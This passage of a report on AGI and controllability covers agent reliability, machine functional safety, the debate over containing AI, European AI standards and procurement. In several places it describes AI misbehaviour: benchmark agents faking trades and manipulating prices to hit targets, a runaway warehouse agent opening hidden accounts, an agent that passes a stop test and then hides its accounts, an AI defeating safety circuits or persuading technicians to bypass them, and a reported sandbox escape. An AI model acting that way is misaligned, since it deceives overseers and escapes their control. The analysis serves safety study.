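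Rabanser and colleagues' findings support part of Savarese's case. Among 15 models released over two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Capability and consistency therefore need to be measured separately. But the researchers also measure safety separately, much as functional safety assesses the severity of a failure on its own. They warn that a reliable agent may still be "pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

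### How far predictability and guardrails help

Predictability does make an agent easier to control. An auditor who reads ten of the distributor's contracts will see any clause that appears in all of them, but would miss a clause that appears in one contract in ten about 35 per cent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also say that an agent's actions are harder to audit when they vary from run to run. They suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot.

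A predictable agent is also easier to limit, because one new rule can end a bad practice everywhere. In *CoffeeBench*, adding one sentence to the prompt that either warned of an audit or banned fraud stopped the inflated trades. The target was still revenue, so the agents then pursued it by legitimate means such as selling below cost, which would ruin a real coffee business. In another version the target was profit, and the researchers closed the loophole by revaluing stock at the end of the period. Inflated trades between the two Astra agents fell from three runs in three to one in three, but the agents began to manipulate the market price used for the revaluation, so their past behaviour was a poor guide to what they would do under the new rule.

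Salesforce relies on operational controls as well as consistency, and these can work even when an agent is erratic. In his first post's section on risk governance, Savarese tells companies to sort uses of AI by how serious a mistake would be, set the confidence an agent needs before it acts alone, monitor it, and pass unusual cases to people. Salesforce calls this keeping a "human at the helm". Goldman reports that the company's agent platform, Agentforce, has filters that can block certain actions. VentureBeat describes further models, called SFR-Guard, that strengthen the software safeguards on what agents do.

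They would help the distributor only if somebody had thought to forbid long return periods. The sales agent had no reason to assign its contracts low confidence, so a confidence threshold wouldn't have sent them to a manager. Savarese's posts on EGI also don't discuss agents that resist correction, or how to shut one down.

A third axis would address part of this. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends also assessing the "recoverability and governability" of AI that acts on the outside world. For the distributor, that would mean measuring how quickly staff could find and renegotiate the affected contracts, and checking whether the agent stopped offering the clause when a manager told it to.

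## Industrial manufacturers and the machine-safety tradition

Industrial machines can cause permanent injuries, so the companies that build them have spent decades planning for control systems that go wrong. Much of that engineering still works when the control system is an AI. These companies' safety methods are more alike than their views of AGI.

### Siemens, Mecalux and the companies that want AGI

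Siemens, the German engineering group, describes AI as a tool for industry. In *The Next Stage of Growth*, its chief executive, Busch (2026), told shareholders that the company was scaling AI as it had once scaled electricity. In *Making AI real*, Neike (2026), the head of its Digital Industries business, presented the approach as a move "from general purpose to industrial purpose", with examples including a model that detects splatters for the carmaker Audi and an AI-driven packaging line at Siemens's factory in Erlangen. According to Washington AI Network's *Siemens AG CEO Roland Busch is Racing to Build AI’s Physical Foundation* (2026), Busch argued in August that manufacturing can return to the United States successfully only if it is more automated than when it left. None of these plans depends on AGI.

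*Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a July 2026 explainer from the warehouse-equipment maker Mecalux, defines AGI as AI that can perform "any intellectual task that a human can" and calls it a long-term objective. Mecalux expects AGI to learn without human intervention and set its own goals. In its main example, one system coordinates warehousing, transport, procurement and customer service. If that system ran out of control, it would be more powerful than a runaway agent that managed only a warehouse.

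Mecalux lists four groups of risks: cyberthreats and dependence on technology, ethical and legal problems, job losses, and concentration of power. It repeatedly calls for human oversight, meaning people who validate decisions and handle exceptions. But it also expects AGI to reduce "the need for constant human oversight in certain operations", and it doesn't consider that an AGI might resist being stopped. It also doesn't mention machine safety, which is surprising for a company whose customers have people and moving machinery in the same building.

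The Chinese technology company Huawei gives AGI a much bigger role, naming it the largest driver of change over the next decade and predicting that it will lead to a "technological singularity", a term for progress so fast that people can no longer foresee or direct it (Huawei, 2025). In the announcement, Huawei doesn't discuss who would be in charge by then, and its only point on governance is that principles such as "AI for All" and "AI for Good" will matter.

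Huawei also believes that AI must enter the physical world to become AGI. One of the forewords to the full report, *智能世界 2035* ("Intelligent World 2035"), describes this as the report's central insight. If Huawei is right, AGI will develop in systems that move things, so machine safety will matter from the start.

Samsung set up laboratories in the United States and South Korea in March 2024 to design chips for AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dr. Donghyuk Woo, Former Google Developer, Leads*. In its plan for "AI-driven factories" by 2030, Samsung describes environments where AI "independently executes optimal decisions".

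The Japanese investment group SoftBank is more ambitious. It agreed to buy the robotics division of the Swiss engineering company ABB for $5.375 billion. In SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business*, its founder, Masayoshi Son, says the two companies will "fuse Artificial Super Intelligence and robotics". According to OODA Loop's *SoftBank to buy ABB robotics unit for $5.4 billion*, Son uses "Artificial Super Intelligence" to mean AI 10,000 times smarter than people.

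These positions fit what each company sells. Huawei, which supplies computing equipment, forecasts a 100,000-fold increase in computing capacity, and Siemens sells the automation that Busch recommends. Five companies can't represent all of manufacturing, and Bosch, Honeywell or Rockwell Automation may see AGI differently.

### Functional safety in a robot cell

Most functional safety work builds on IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems that other standards adapt for cars, railways, machinery and chemical plants. IEC 61508 defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and safety as freedom from intolerable risk, as quoted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). By this definition, a safe machine can still carry some risk.

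Suppose the distributor installs a fenced cell where a robot arm packs boxes. An AI planner chooses the arm's movements, and staff open a gate several times a day to clear jams.

Engineers begin by identifying hazards. Here, one hazard is that the planner might swing the arm while somebody is inside. They also consider misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as a worker entering without telling anyone. IEC 61508 ranks the remedies. The best is a design without the hazard, such as an arm too weak to injure anybody. Guards and protective devices come next, and instructions to users come last. Functional safety deals with the protective devices.

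The engineers then decide what the protective function must do and how reliably it must do it, which Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, treats as two separate requirements. In this cell, the function cuts power to the arm when the gate opens. IEC 61508 expresses the required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL):

| Level | Low demand: average chance of failing when needed | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
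|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In a poster, the electronics maker PR electronics defines low demand as less than once a year and high demand as more than once a year. The gate opens several times a day, so the right-hand column applies. This example assumes that the risk assessment requires SIL 2.

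Finally, the engineers build a stop circuit that works without the planner. A switch detects the open gate, a safety controller receives the signal, and a pair of contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) cuts power to the motors. The planner can't send commands to any of these parts. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial equipment, explains in a product guide that engineers must add up the failure rates along such a chain. With illustrative rates for the switch, the controller and the pair of contactors, the sum is:

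5 × 10⁻⁸ + 1 × 10⁻⁸ + 9 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour

This is within the SIL 2 band and amounts to one dangerous failure in about 6.7 million hours, or 760 years for one cell running day and night. A company with 1,000 such cells should expect about 1.3 dangerous failures a year. A failure would injure someone only if they entered the cell while the arm was moving and before anyone had found the fault.

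The arm also takes time to stop. If it takes half a second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the gate has to be more than 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach.

Besides a low enough sum, ABB's *SIL Methodology Brochure* requires engineers to check how well the equipment tolerates hardware faults and whether the design method was good enough to prevent built-in mistakes. A programming error, for example, has no wear rate and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur.

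Adding a second stop circuit helps less than one might expect. 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives formulas for functions in low demand. Leaving out repair times and faults that the equipment detects by itself, they reduce to:

- One circuit: λT/2
- Two circuits, either of which can stop the machine: ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

Here λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures per hour, T is the hours between tests, and β is the share of failures that disable both circuits at once, for example because a technician set both wrongly. With one hidden failure per million hours and a test every year, a single circuit fails about once in 230 demands. Two circuits with no shared causes of failure would both fail about once in 39,000 demands. But if just 5 per cent of failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 4,100 demands, and shared causes account for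 90 per cent of the remaining risk.

These calculations don't include the planner's error rate. Even if the planner chose a dangerous movement every hour, the arm would still stop when somebody came through the gate. This helps because the planner's reliability would be very hard to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it made fewer than one dangerous error per million hours, engineers would need about three million hours of testing without such an error. This would take one robot more than 340 years. A thousand robots could do it in about four months, but any update to the planner could invalidate the result.

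### AI inside and outside the safety function

The Indian document reproduces, unchanged, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469. It offers guidance but sets no binding requirements. When the report came out, mature functional safety standards didn't cover AI, and some prohibited its use.

TR 5469 sorts AI by its relation to the safety function. Applied to the robot cell, the usage levels look like this:

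| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within the safety system | A camera system recognises a person and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but makes no decisions | AI looks for signs of wear in the gate switch |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | AI helps write the safety controller's software |
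| C | Sits outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | AI schedules maintenance, which changes how often people open the gate |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function | The planner, if the engineers isolate it properly |

A second scale describes how well engineers can assess the technology. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs extra methods, such as additional testing. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. TR 5469 describes deep learning models as more likely to belong in Class II or III.

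At level D, however, engineers can use the existing approach for all three classes, so a company may run an AI that nobody understands, provided it can't affect the safety function. If the distributor replaced the gate switch with the camera system, the AI would move to level A1, and a Class III model would have no accepted route to approval.

Level D is reasonable for this cell because the demands on its safety devices come from people opening the gate. A planner that often drove the arm towards its limits could instead fall under level C, because it would place more demands on any device enforcing those limits, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate as an example of that level.

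AGI as Mecalux describes it would be especially hard to use above level D because it would learn continuously. TR 5469's example classification allows learning during operation only at level D, since a system that keeps changing no longer matches the version engineers tested.

TR 5469 also describes ways to restrict an AI. A monitor can hand over to a simpler controller, or cut the power, when the AI's output looks unsafe. A "safety cage" lets the AI choose freely within set limits, such as a maximum speed, and blocks everything else. If the limits are too tight, the AI just copies the limiter and adds nothing. If they don't account for momentum, a robot arm may be moving too fast to stop before it leaves its permitted area.

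These methods have limits that matter for AGI. TR 5469 says a technical supervisor is sometimes not feasible, such as when decisions are highly complex or a system has learned new behaviours. Human supervisors don't always help either. In one example, a driver who can't see black ice takes over from a self-driving car because it seems to be going too slowly.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, its entry at the German standards body DIN. The British standards body BSI says the series also covers how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the project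 page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* is a parallel document for carmakers that covers AI that performs inadequately as well as AI that malfunctions.

### The argument for limiting power

Engineers who use an independent stop circuit need to know how far the robot arm can reach, how quickly it stops and how often the circuit fails, all of which they can measure. They don't have to settle whether the AI model that plans its movements is intelligent, honest or aligned. This is a great advantage for a company that can't inspect a frontier lab's training methods. The circuit also keeps working when a supplier replaces the model with a more capable one.

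Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In their account, greater capability leads to loss of control only if it first brings greater power. They would concentrate on preventing a superintelligence from gaining power, whereas people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume it will gain power and try to make sure it uses that power well.

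Their methods include fail-safes, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold, and redundant components. They also borrow the cybersecurity principle of "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. They would make actions reversible where possible and have simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. They are sceptical of having people approve every action, because either people end up approving actions without scrutiny or the company loses business to a less careful rival.

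Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to trust AI systems only gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of anything important. They argue that careless companies often do worse in the market too, citing the self-driving company Cruise, which lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

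They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help show whether it is. They recognise that an AI might behave well in tests and badly once it has power, but consider deception an engineering problem. Defenders can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards outside the model.

This part of the case doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that the original made separate arguments about jobs and misuse, and that only the jobs argument depends on the speed of adoption. A reader could likewise expect AI to transform the economy quickly and still want a stop circuit on every robot.

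### Hazards, boundaries and adversaries

The engineers' method depends on a list of hazards. IEC 61508 defines a safety function in relation to "a specific hazardous event", so engineers cannot design one for an event they have not thought of. The list is short for the robot cell, because an arm bolted to the floor can do few things. It is longer for the whole warehouse, because robots that each obey their own safety limits can still block an aisle together. For an AGI that can write software, send messages and hire contractors, any list would have large gaps.

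The method also works best in a bounded setting with a safe state. The cell has a fence, and an arm without power is safe as long as its brakes hold. A driverless lorry on a motorway is harder to make safe, because stopping in the wrong lane can cause a crash, though engineers can still design it to pull onto the hard shoulder. An AI agent on the internet may have no safe state. Once the runaway warehouse agent had opened accounts elsewhere, the distributor had no single power supply to cut and couldn't be sure it had found them all.

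Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the agent should never have had enough access to open those accounts. That is good advice that a company can follow, but the most useful agents need broad access. The single system Mecalux envisions to run procurement, transport and customer service would need nearly complete access.

Calculations like those for the stop circuit also assume that failures aren't strategic. A contactor wears out at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching, so engineers can measure that rate and multiply it by the hours of use. An AI that wanted to avoid shutdown could look for the one combination of conditions in which the safeguards fail. It might also find a weakness that all of them share, and shared weaknesses accounted for most of the remaining risk even when failures were accidental. TR 5469 covers deliberate attacks, but mainly attacks by people on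 an AI through malicious inputs.

AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because it gives people time to find better solutions, but argues that ordinary cybersecurity relies on assumptions that a hostile superintelligence would break. Defenders usually know which of their own tools they can trust, and their attackers have limited resources and remain subject to the law. An intelligence agency facing a rival state can't rely on passwords alone, so it also checks whether its own staff are loyal. By analogy, the group thinks people need AI that doesn't want to defeat the safeguards.

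Much of this disagreement stems from different predictions about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI, and predict that it won't greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project sees no reason for progress to stop near human level.

Events in 2026 gave each side some support. The sandbox escape by OpenAI's models showed that a software boundary can fail against AI well short of superintelligence. GPT-6 Astra's clean result on the test that followed fits the view that such failures are an engineering problem, but Astra was also harder to monitor, so passing one test offers only limited reassurance.

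In the robot cell, the assumption about strategy can hold even for a very capable planner. If the gate switch is on a hard-wired circuit with no data connection, the planner cannot directly interfere with it. The protection weakens if the planner and the safety controller share a network, or if a technician asks the planner how to maintain the circuit. An AGI could then defeat the circuit by attacking its software or persuading the technician to bypass it.

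Even a perfect stop circuit limits only the machine it is connected to. If an AGI controlled the robot arm, the circuit could protect everyone who came through the gate. But if the same AGI also had access to the distributor's bank account, opening the gate wouldn't stop it from making a payment.

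## AGI and controllability in technical standards

The distributor's engineers could look up the requirements for SIL 2 because committees had already agreed on them in IEC 61508. Other committees, which include people from IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, are now writing standards for AI. If companies' descriptions of AGI have any influence beyond their own websites, technical standards are a likely place to find it.

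### How a standard gains legal effect

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. These bodies send experts, many of them company employees, to a joint international subcommittee on AI called SC 42. The experts write a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on successive versions until they approve one for publication. Some of the documents set requirements, while others, such as the technical report TR 5469 on functional safety, only give guidance. Companies don't have to follow either kind unless a law or contract requires it.

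A harmonised standard carries more weight. It is a European standard that gives products following it a legal presumption of conformity with an EU law. The EU's AI Act depends on such standards because it sets only broad requirements for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Companies need the standards to find out what, say, adequate human oversight involves in practice. In a letter of February 2026, the European Commission explained the procedure:

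1. The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Commission officials attend and advise on the law, but they don't write or vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC open each draft to public comment.
4. The national standards bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law.
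6. If the text passes, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts at this point.

The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

A company may comply with the Act without following the harmonised standard, but it then has to prove compliance without the presumption. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a 2025 letter to the Commission, this can be so hard that the standard becomes the only practical route. For this reason, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

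### The entry on AGI in ISO/IEC 22989

The basic vocabulary for this work is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which engineers call by its number, ISO/IEC 22989. Five of its terms bear on AGI and control:

| Term | Meaning in ISO/IEC 22989 |
|---|---|
| General AI, or AGI | An AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance" |
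| Narrow AI | An AI system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem" |
| Autonomy | The system can change its intended use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight |
| Heteronomy | The system operates under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight |
| Controllability | A person or another outside agent can intervene in how the system works |

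The definition of AGI in ISO/IEC 22989 is easy to meet, and today's general-purpose chatbots arguably do. It doesn't compare the system with people or specify who decides what is satisfactory. According to a note, people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do "all tasks that a human can perform". No system without a body could meet that stronger definition, because the standard counts physical actions as tasks, whereas Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind count only non-physical ones. A supplier could therefore correctly call its chatbot an AGI "as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" while the buyer imagined something far more capable.

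General AI and controllability are far apart in the document. Clause 5.2, near the start of the chapter on concepts, covers general and narrow AI. Controllability is covered in clause 5.15.5, under trustworthiness, next to robustness, reliability and explainability. The definition of AGI cross-references "AI system", "task" and "narrow AI", but not controllability or autonomy.

As with the researchers' definitions of AGI, this separation is reasonable. Any AI system can be controllable or not, so one entry is enough.

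The ISO/IEC definitions also connect AGI to controllability indirectly. ISO/IEC define AGI as a type of AI system, and an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", so under these definitions an AGI works towards goals that people have set. If it replaced them with its own, it would fit the definition of autonomy but no longer clearly fit the definition of an AI system. Mecalux, by contrast, expects AGI to set its own goals, and Gartner's definition allows for "novel goals".

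OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems". Under the ISO/IEC definition, those would be systems that can change their own goals without oversight, which OpenAI presumably did not mean. The warehouse agent was only automated while it kept to the manager's limits, and became autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense when it kept ordering through its own accounts. Engineers thus already have a standard word for part of what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control, but most readers would think "autonomous" describes a good quality.

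CEN approved the vocabulary as a European standard in June 2023, without changing it. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition, lists 34 countries whose standards bodies had to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standard by the end of 2023. Their adoption of the text spread the ISO/IEC definition of AGI across Europe but did not make the document a harmonised standard. As of February 2026, the Commission had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal.

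The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that SC 42 has since worked on an amendment about generative AI, which national bodies approved with comments. The subcommittee also has one project on describing the methods and capabilities of AI systems and another on human oversight, so it still treats ability and control as separate subjects.

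### Standards for taking control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers whether a controller can observe the system's state, how the system moves from one state to another, and the process and cost of transferring control between the system and a person. It also covers how to react to uncertainty during the transfer and how to verify and validate the arrangements.

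If the distributor's manager stopped the warehouse agent halfway through an order, the company might have paid for goods without booking a lorry to collect them. The manager would need to know which orders were open, who could finish them and how long the handover would take. Testing a shutdown in advance would be much cheaper for the company than discovering these problems during an emergency.

The scope of TS 8200 does not mention systems that resist the transfer of control, though its methods would help somewhat with them. A manager who can see everything an agent is doing is more likely to notice resistance, and a test would expose an agent that always ignored a stop command. But the runaway agent had accounts the manager didn't know about, so the manager could observe only part of its state. An agent that obeyed stop commands during the test and hid its accounts afterwards would have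 passed.

Two newer drafts deal with human oversight. SC 42's ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on how people control and monitor AI systems, and the national bodies were due to finish voting on it in February 2026. JTC 21's prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It matters more to companies in Europe because it is one of the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act. According to The European Files, that request covers ten subjects, including human oversight, risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity.

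The Act itself answers the fourth of the five questions, whether anyone must be able to correct or stop the system. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can intervene in it or halt it, for example with a stop button. The requirement depends on what a company uses the system for, not on whether it counts as AGI. The distributor's agent, however capable, would probably fall outside the high-risk category if it only reordered stock, but might fall inside if it also decided which employees got which shifts.

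### Who sits on JTC 21

In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published an investigation into who was writing these European standards. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct restricts experts from revealing who else was in the room. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom others had named in posts, and a few from conference profiles and similar pages. They found 143 people:

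| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| No breakdown given | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. The largest groups came from a few multinationals. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, and Amazon had two. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several, and consultants don't have to declare which client is paying them.

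Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every person's membership, and some members don't mention the committee online. The group sees no reason to assume that this biased its count, but consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on the committee, because doing so can attract clients.

The sample was also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57 of them, and corporations and consultancies would have held between 39 and 68 per cent of the seats, depending on who those 57 were.

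The Commission didn't dispute the main finding, however. It acknowledged that most participants came from industry and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It had no official figures, but said that clearly more experts from civil society took part than for other safety laws.

A year later, the European Commission gave a different account, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure comes from JTC 21's survey of its own members in March 2025. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or who counted as independent.

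The two counts may not conflict, because the survey may have classed consultants as independents. Doing the same in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would lower the corporate share from 55 to 38 per cent and give everyone else a clear majority. If the survey did class them that way, whether business dominates JTC 21 depends mainly on how one classifies consultants.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because the national standards bodies cast the votes. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies, which a small company usually can't do. Two of the 89 members of the British committee on AI came from civil society. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who raised similar points and turned out to "have the same line manager". An officer on another national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most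 five write the text.

Smaller organisations do hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Both receive EU money for their work on standards. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year, which covers all subjects, not only AI.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

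In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

The Commission replied that it could see only which national body had appointed each expert. It argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the Court's ruling on public access to finished standards does not cover them. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups because these would exclude AI companies and their expertise.

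That last argument is a persuasive reason not to ban companies from the committee, but a weak reason to keep their names secret, since a company can contribute its expertise under its own name. The argument about access is also less settled than the Commission suggested. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, an April 2026 letter, notes that the Court has taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

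The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct and did not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21 or whether their presence has changed what the standards require.

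### Whether membership shaped the text

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that when a standard is drafted, "those who already have a policy can set the frame." Shrishak said that work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on the subject submits it, because a standard close to that policy will be cheap to follow.

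This is a plausible account from somebody who has seen the process. But Shrishak didn't name a company, policy or clause, so the account shows how influence could work without identifying a case in which it did.

The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A Microsoft employee edited the standard in the international committee, SC 42, and also edited the corresponding European work in JTC 21. An anonymous expert who sits on both committees reported "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act.

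Other experts objected that 42001 is about an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act is about products, and that its concept of risk covers risks to the organisation. The expert on both committees said this concept would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profit. The Commission agreed that the standard was unsuitable. After more than a year's delay, JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, reusing the parts of the international text that fitted. It put 42001 forward for adoption as an ordinary European standard, without the legal presumption.

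Companies may well have gained from this, because an unsuitable text became the starting point and its opponents had to argue against it line by line. Some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay, but ETUC reported from a November 2025 meeting that the Commission attributed the delays in JTC 21's work largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Either way, the companies did not get the outcome they reportedly wanted. The episode doesn't show that 42001 came from Microsoft's internal policy, because an editor has to record what the committee agrees as well as propose wording.

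The public evidence therefore shows that companies were present and that some of them pushed for a particular text, but not that a company's internal policy entered a standard. Early contributions, successive drafts and the experts' comments on them could show such a case. CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with participating bodies, so the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that none exists.

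Even less evidence connects companies' descriptions of AGI with the entry in ISO/IEC 22989. IBM's explainer and McKinsey's second guide date from 2024, two years after the standard, so they can't have influenced it. McKinsey's first guide came out in 2020, early enough to influence the standard, but the ISO/IEC entry contains nothing like its list of seven capabilities. The entry's vague wording about satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks looks more like a compromise between experts than any company's definition. IBM had people on these committees who may have contributed to the entry, but the published text doesn't credit individual definitions to anyone.

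### The AI Act standards in late 2026

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. In February 2025, the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Later that year it sent the cybersecurity draft back for extensive changes.

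CEN and CENELEC published the first of the requested standards in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated that month. JTC 21 wrote this standard, which covers quality management, after the dispute over 42001. It gains legal effect only when cited in the Official Journal. The other standards, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

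The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were missing. The rules for uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only bought time. For a company deploying agents in 2026, the Act's requirement for a way to stop a high-risk system isn't yet in force, and no finished European standard explains how to meet it.

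No harmonised standard covers general-purpose AI models, the models most likely to become AGI. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested one and was directing developers to its Code of Practice. The code covers loss of control, but it is voluntary and does not give developers the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

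## What buyers of AI ask suppliers to prove

Because the European AI standards are unfinished, a company buying an AI agent in 2026 has to specify in its own contract how it can stop the agent. Suppose a distributor wants to replace its warehouse agent. Its purchasing officer reads an analyst's report, draws up a shortlist, sends the suppliers a questionnaire, negotiates a contract and then monitors the chosen agent. A description of AGI could affect any of these steps, but it is most likely to do so early, before anyone has written down what the company needs.

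### From analyst report to shortlist

Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, who study technology markets at the University of Edinburgh, have done the best-known research on how analyst firms influence purchases. Their 2009 paper, *The sociology of a market analysis tool*, examines Gartner's Magic Quadrant, a chart that sorts a market's suppliers by "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". Buyers use the chart to help them choose because they can't easily judge how a supplier will behave after the sale. Pollock and Williams argue that the chart therefore reshapes the market as well as describing it. In later work, they describe how analysts also name new kinds of technology and decide which products belong to them.

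Their research is qualitative, so it explains how the influence works but not how many purchases it changes. It also concerns products that buyers can compare, such as business software. It is stronger evidence that Gartner's opinion of a supplier matters than that Gartner's definition of AGI does.

Expectations about AGI seem more likely to affect the terms of a purchase than the choice of supplier. If the distributor believed Forrester's forecasts, it might sign for one year instead of five, so that it could soon switch to a more capable agent. It might also stop requiring the manager to approve large orders, on the grounds that agents will soon need little supervision. That would remove a safeguard before anyone had tested the new agent without it. The contract would not mention AGI in either case, so the influence would be hard to trace.

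Suppliers can also introduce their own descriptions when a buyer asks them what is available. But these written answers are becoming less useful. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* that US agencies are receiving so many AI-generated replies to their market research that officials are working on a government-wide response.

### Questions and tests

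HECVAT, a questionnaire that many universities send to software suppliers, has included AI questions since 2025. It asks whether the customer can disable AI features, whether a language model has limited privileges by default and whether its actions require human intervention. These questions are about operational control, and a buyer can ask them without any view on AGI.

The weakness is that suppliers fill in the answers themselves. A supplier could truthfully say that the customer can switch off its agent because it has a setting for this, without having tested what happens to a half-finished order. The runaway warehouse agent would also have passed, since the manager could revoke its passwords.

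IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard for buying AI, tells the buyer to define the problem before evaluating suppliers and products. This makes a supplier's account of AGI less likely to determine what the buyer asks for. The distributor would write down that it needs correct orders within a €5,000 limit, and a supplier's claim to be close to AGI would not count as proof that its product meets either requirement.

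### The US budget office's memo

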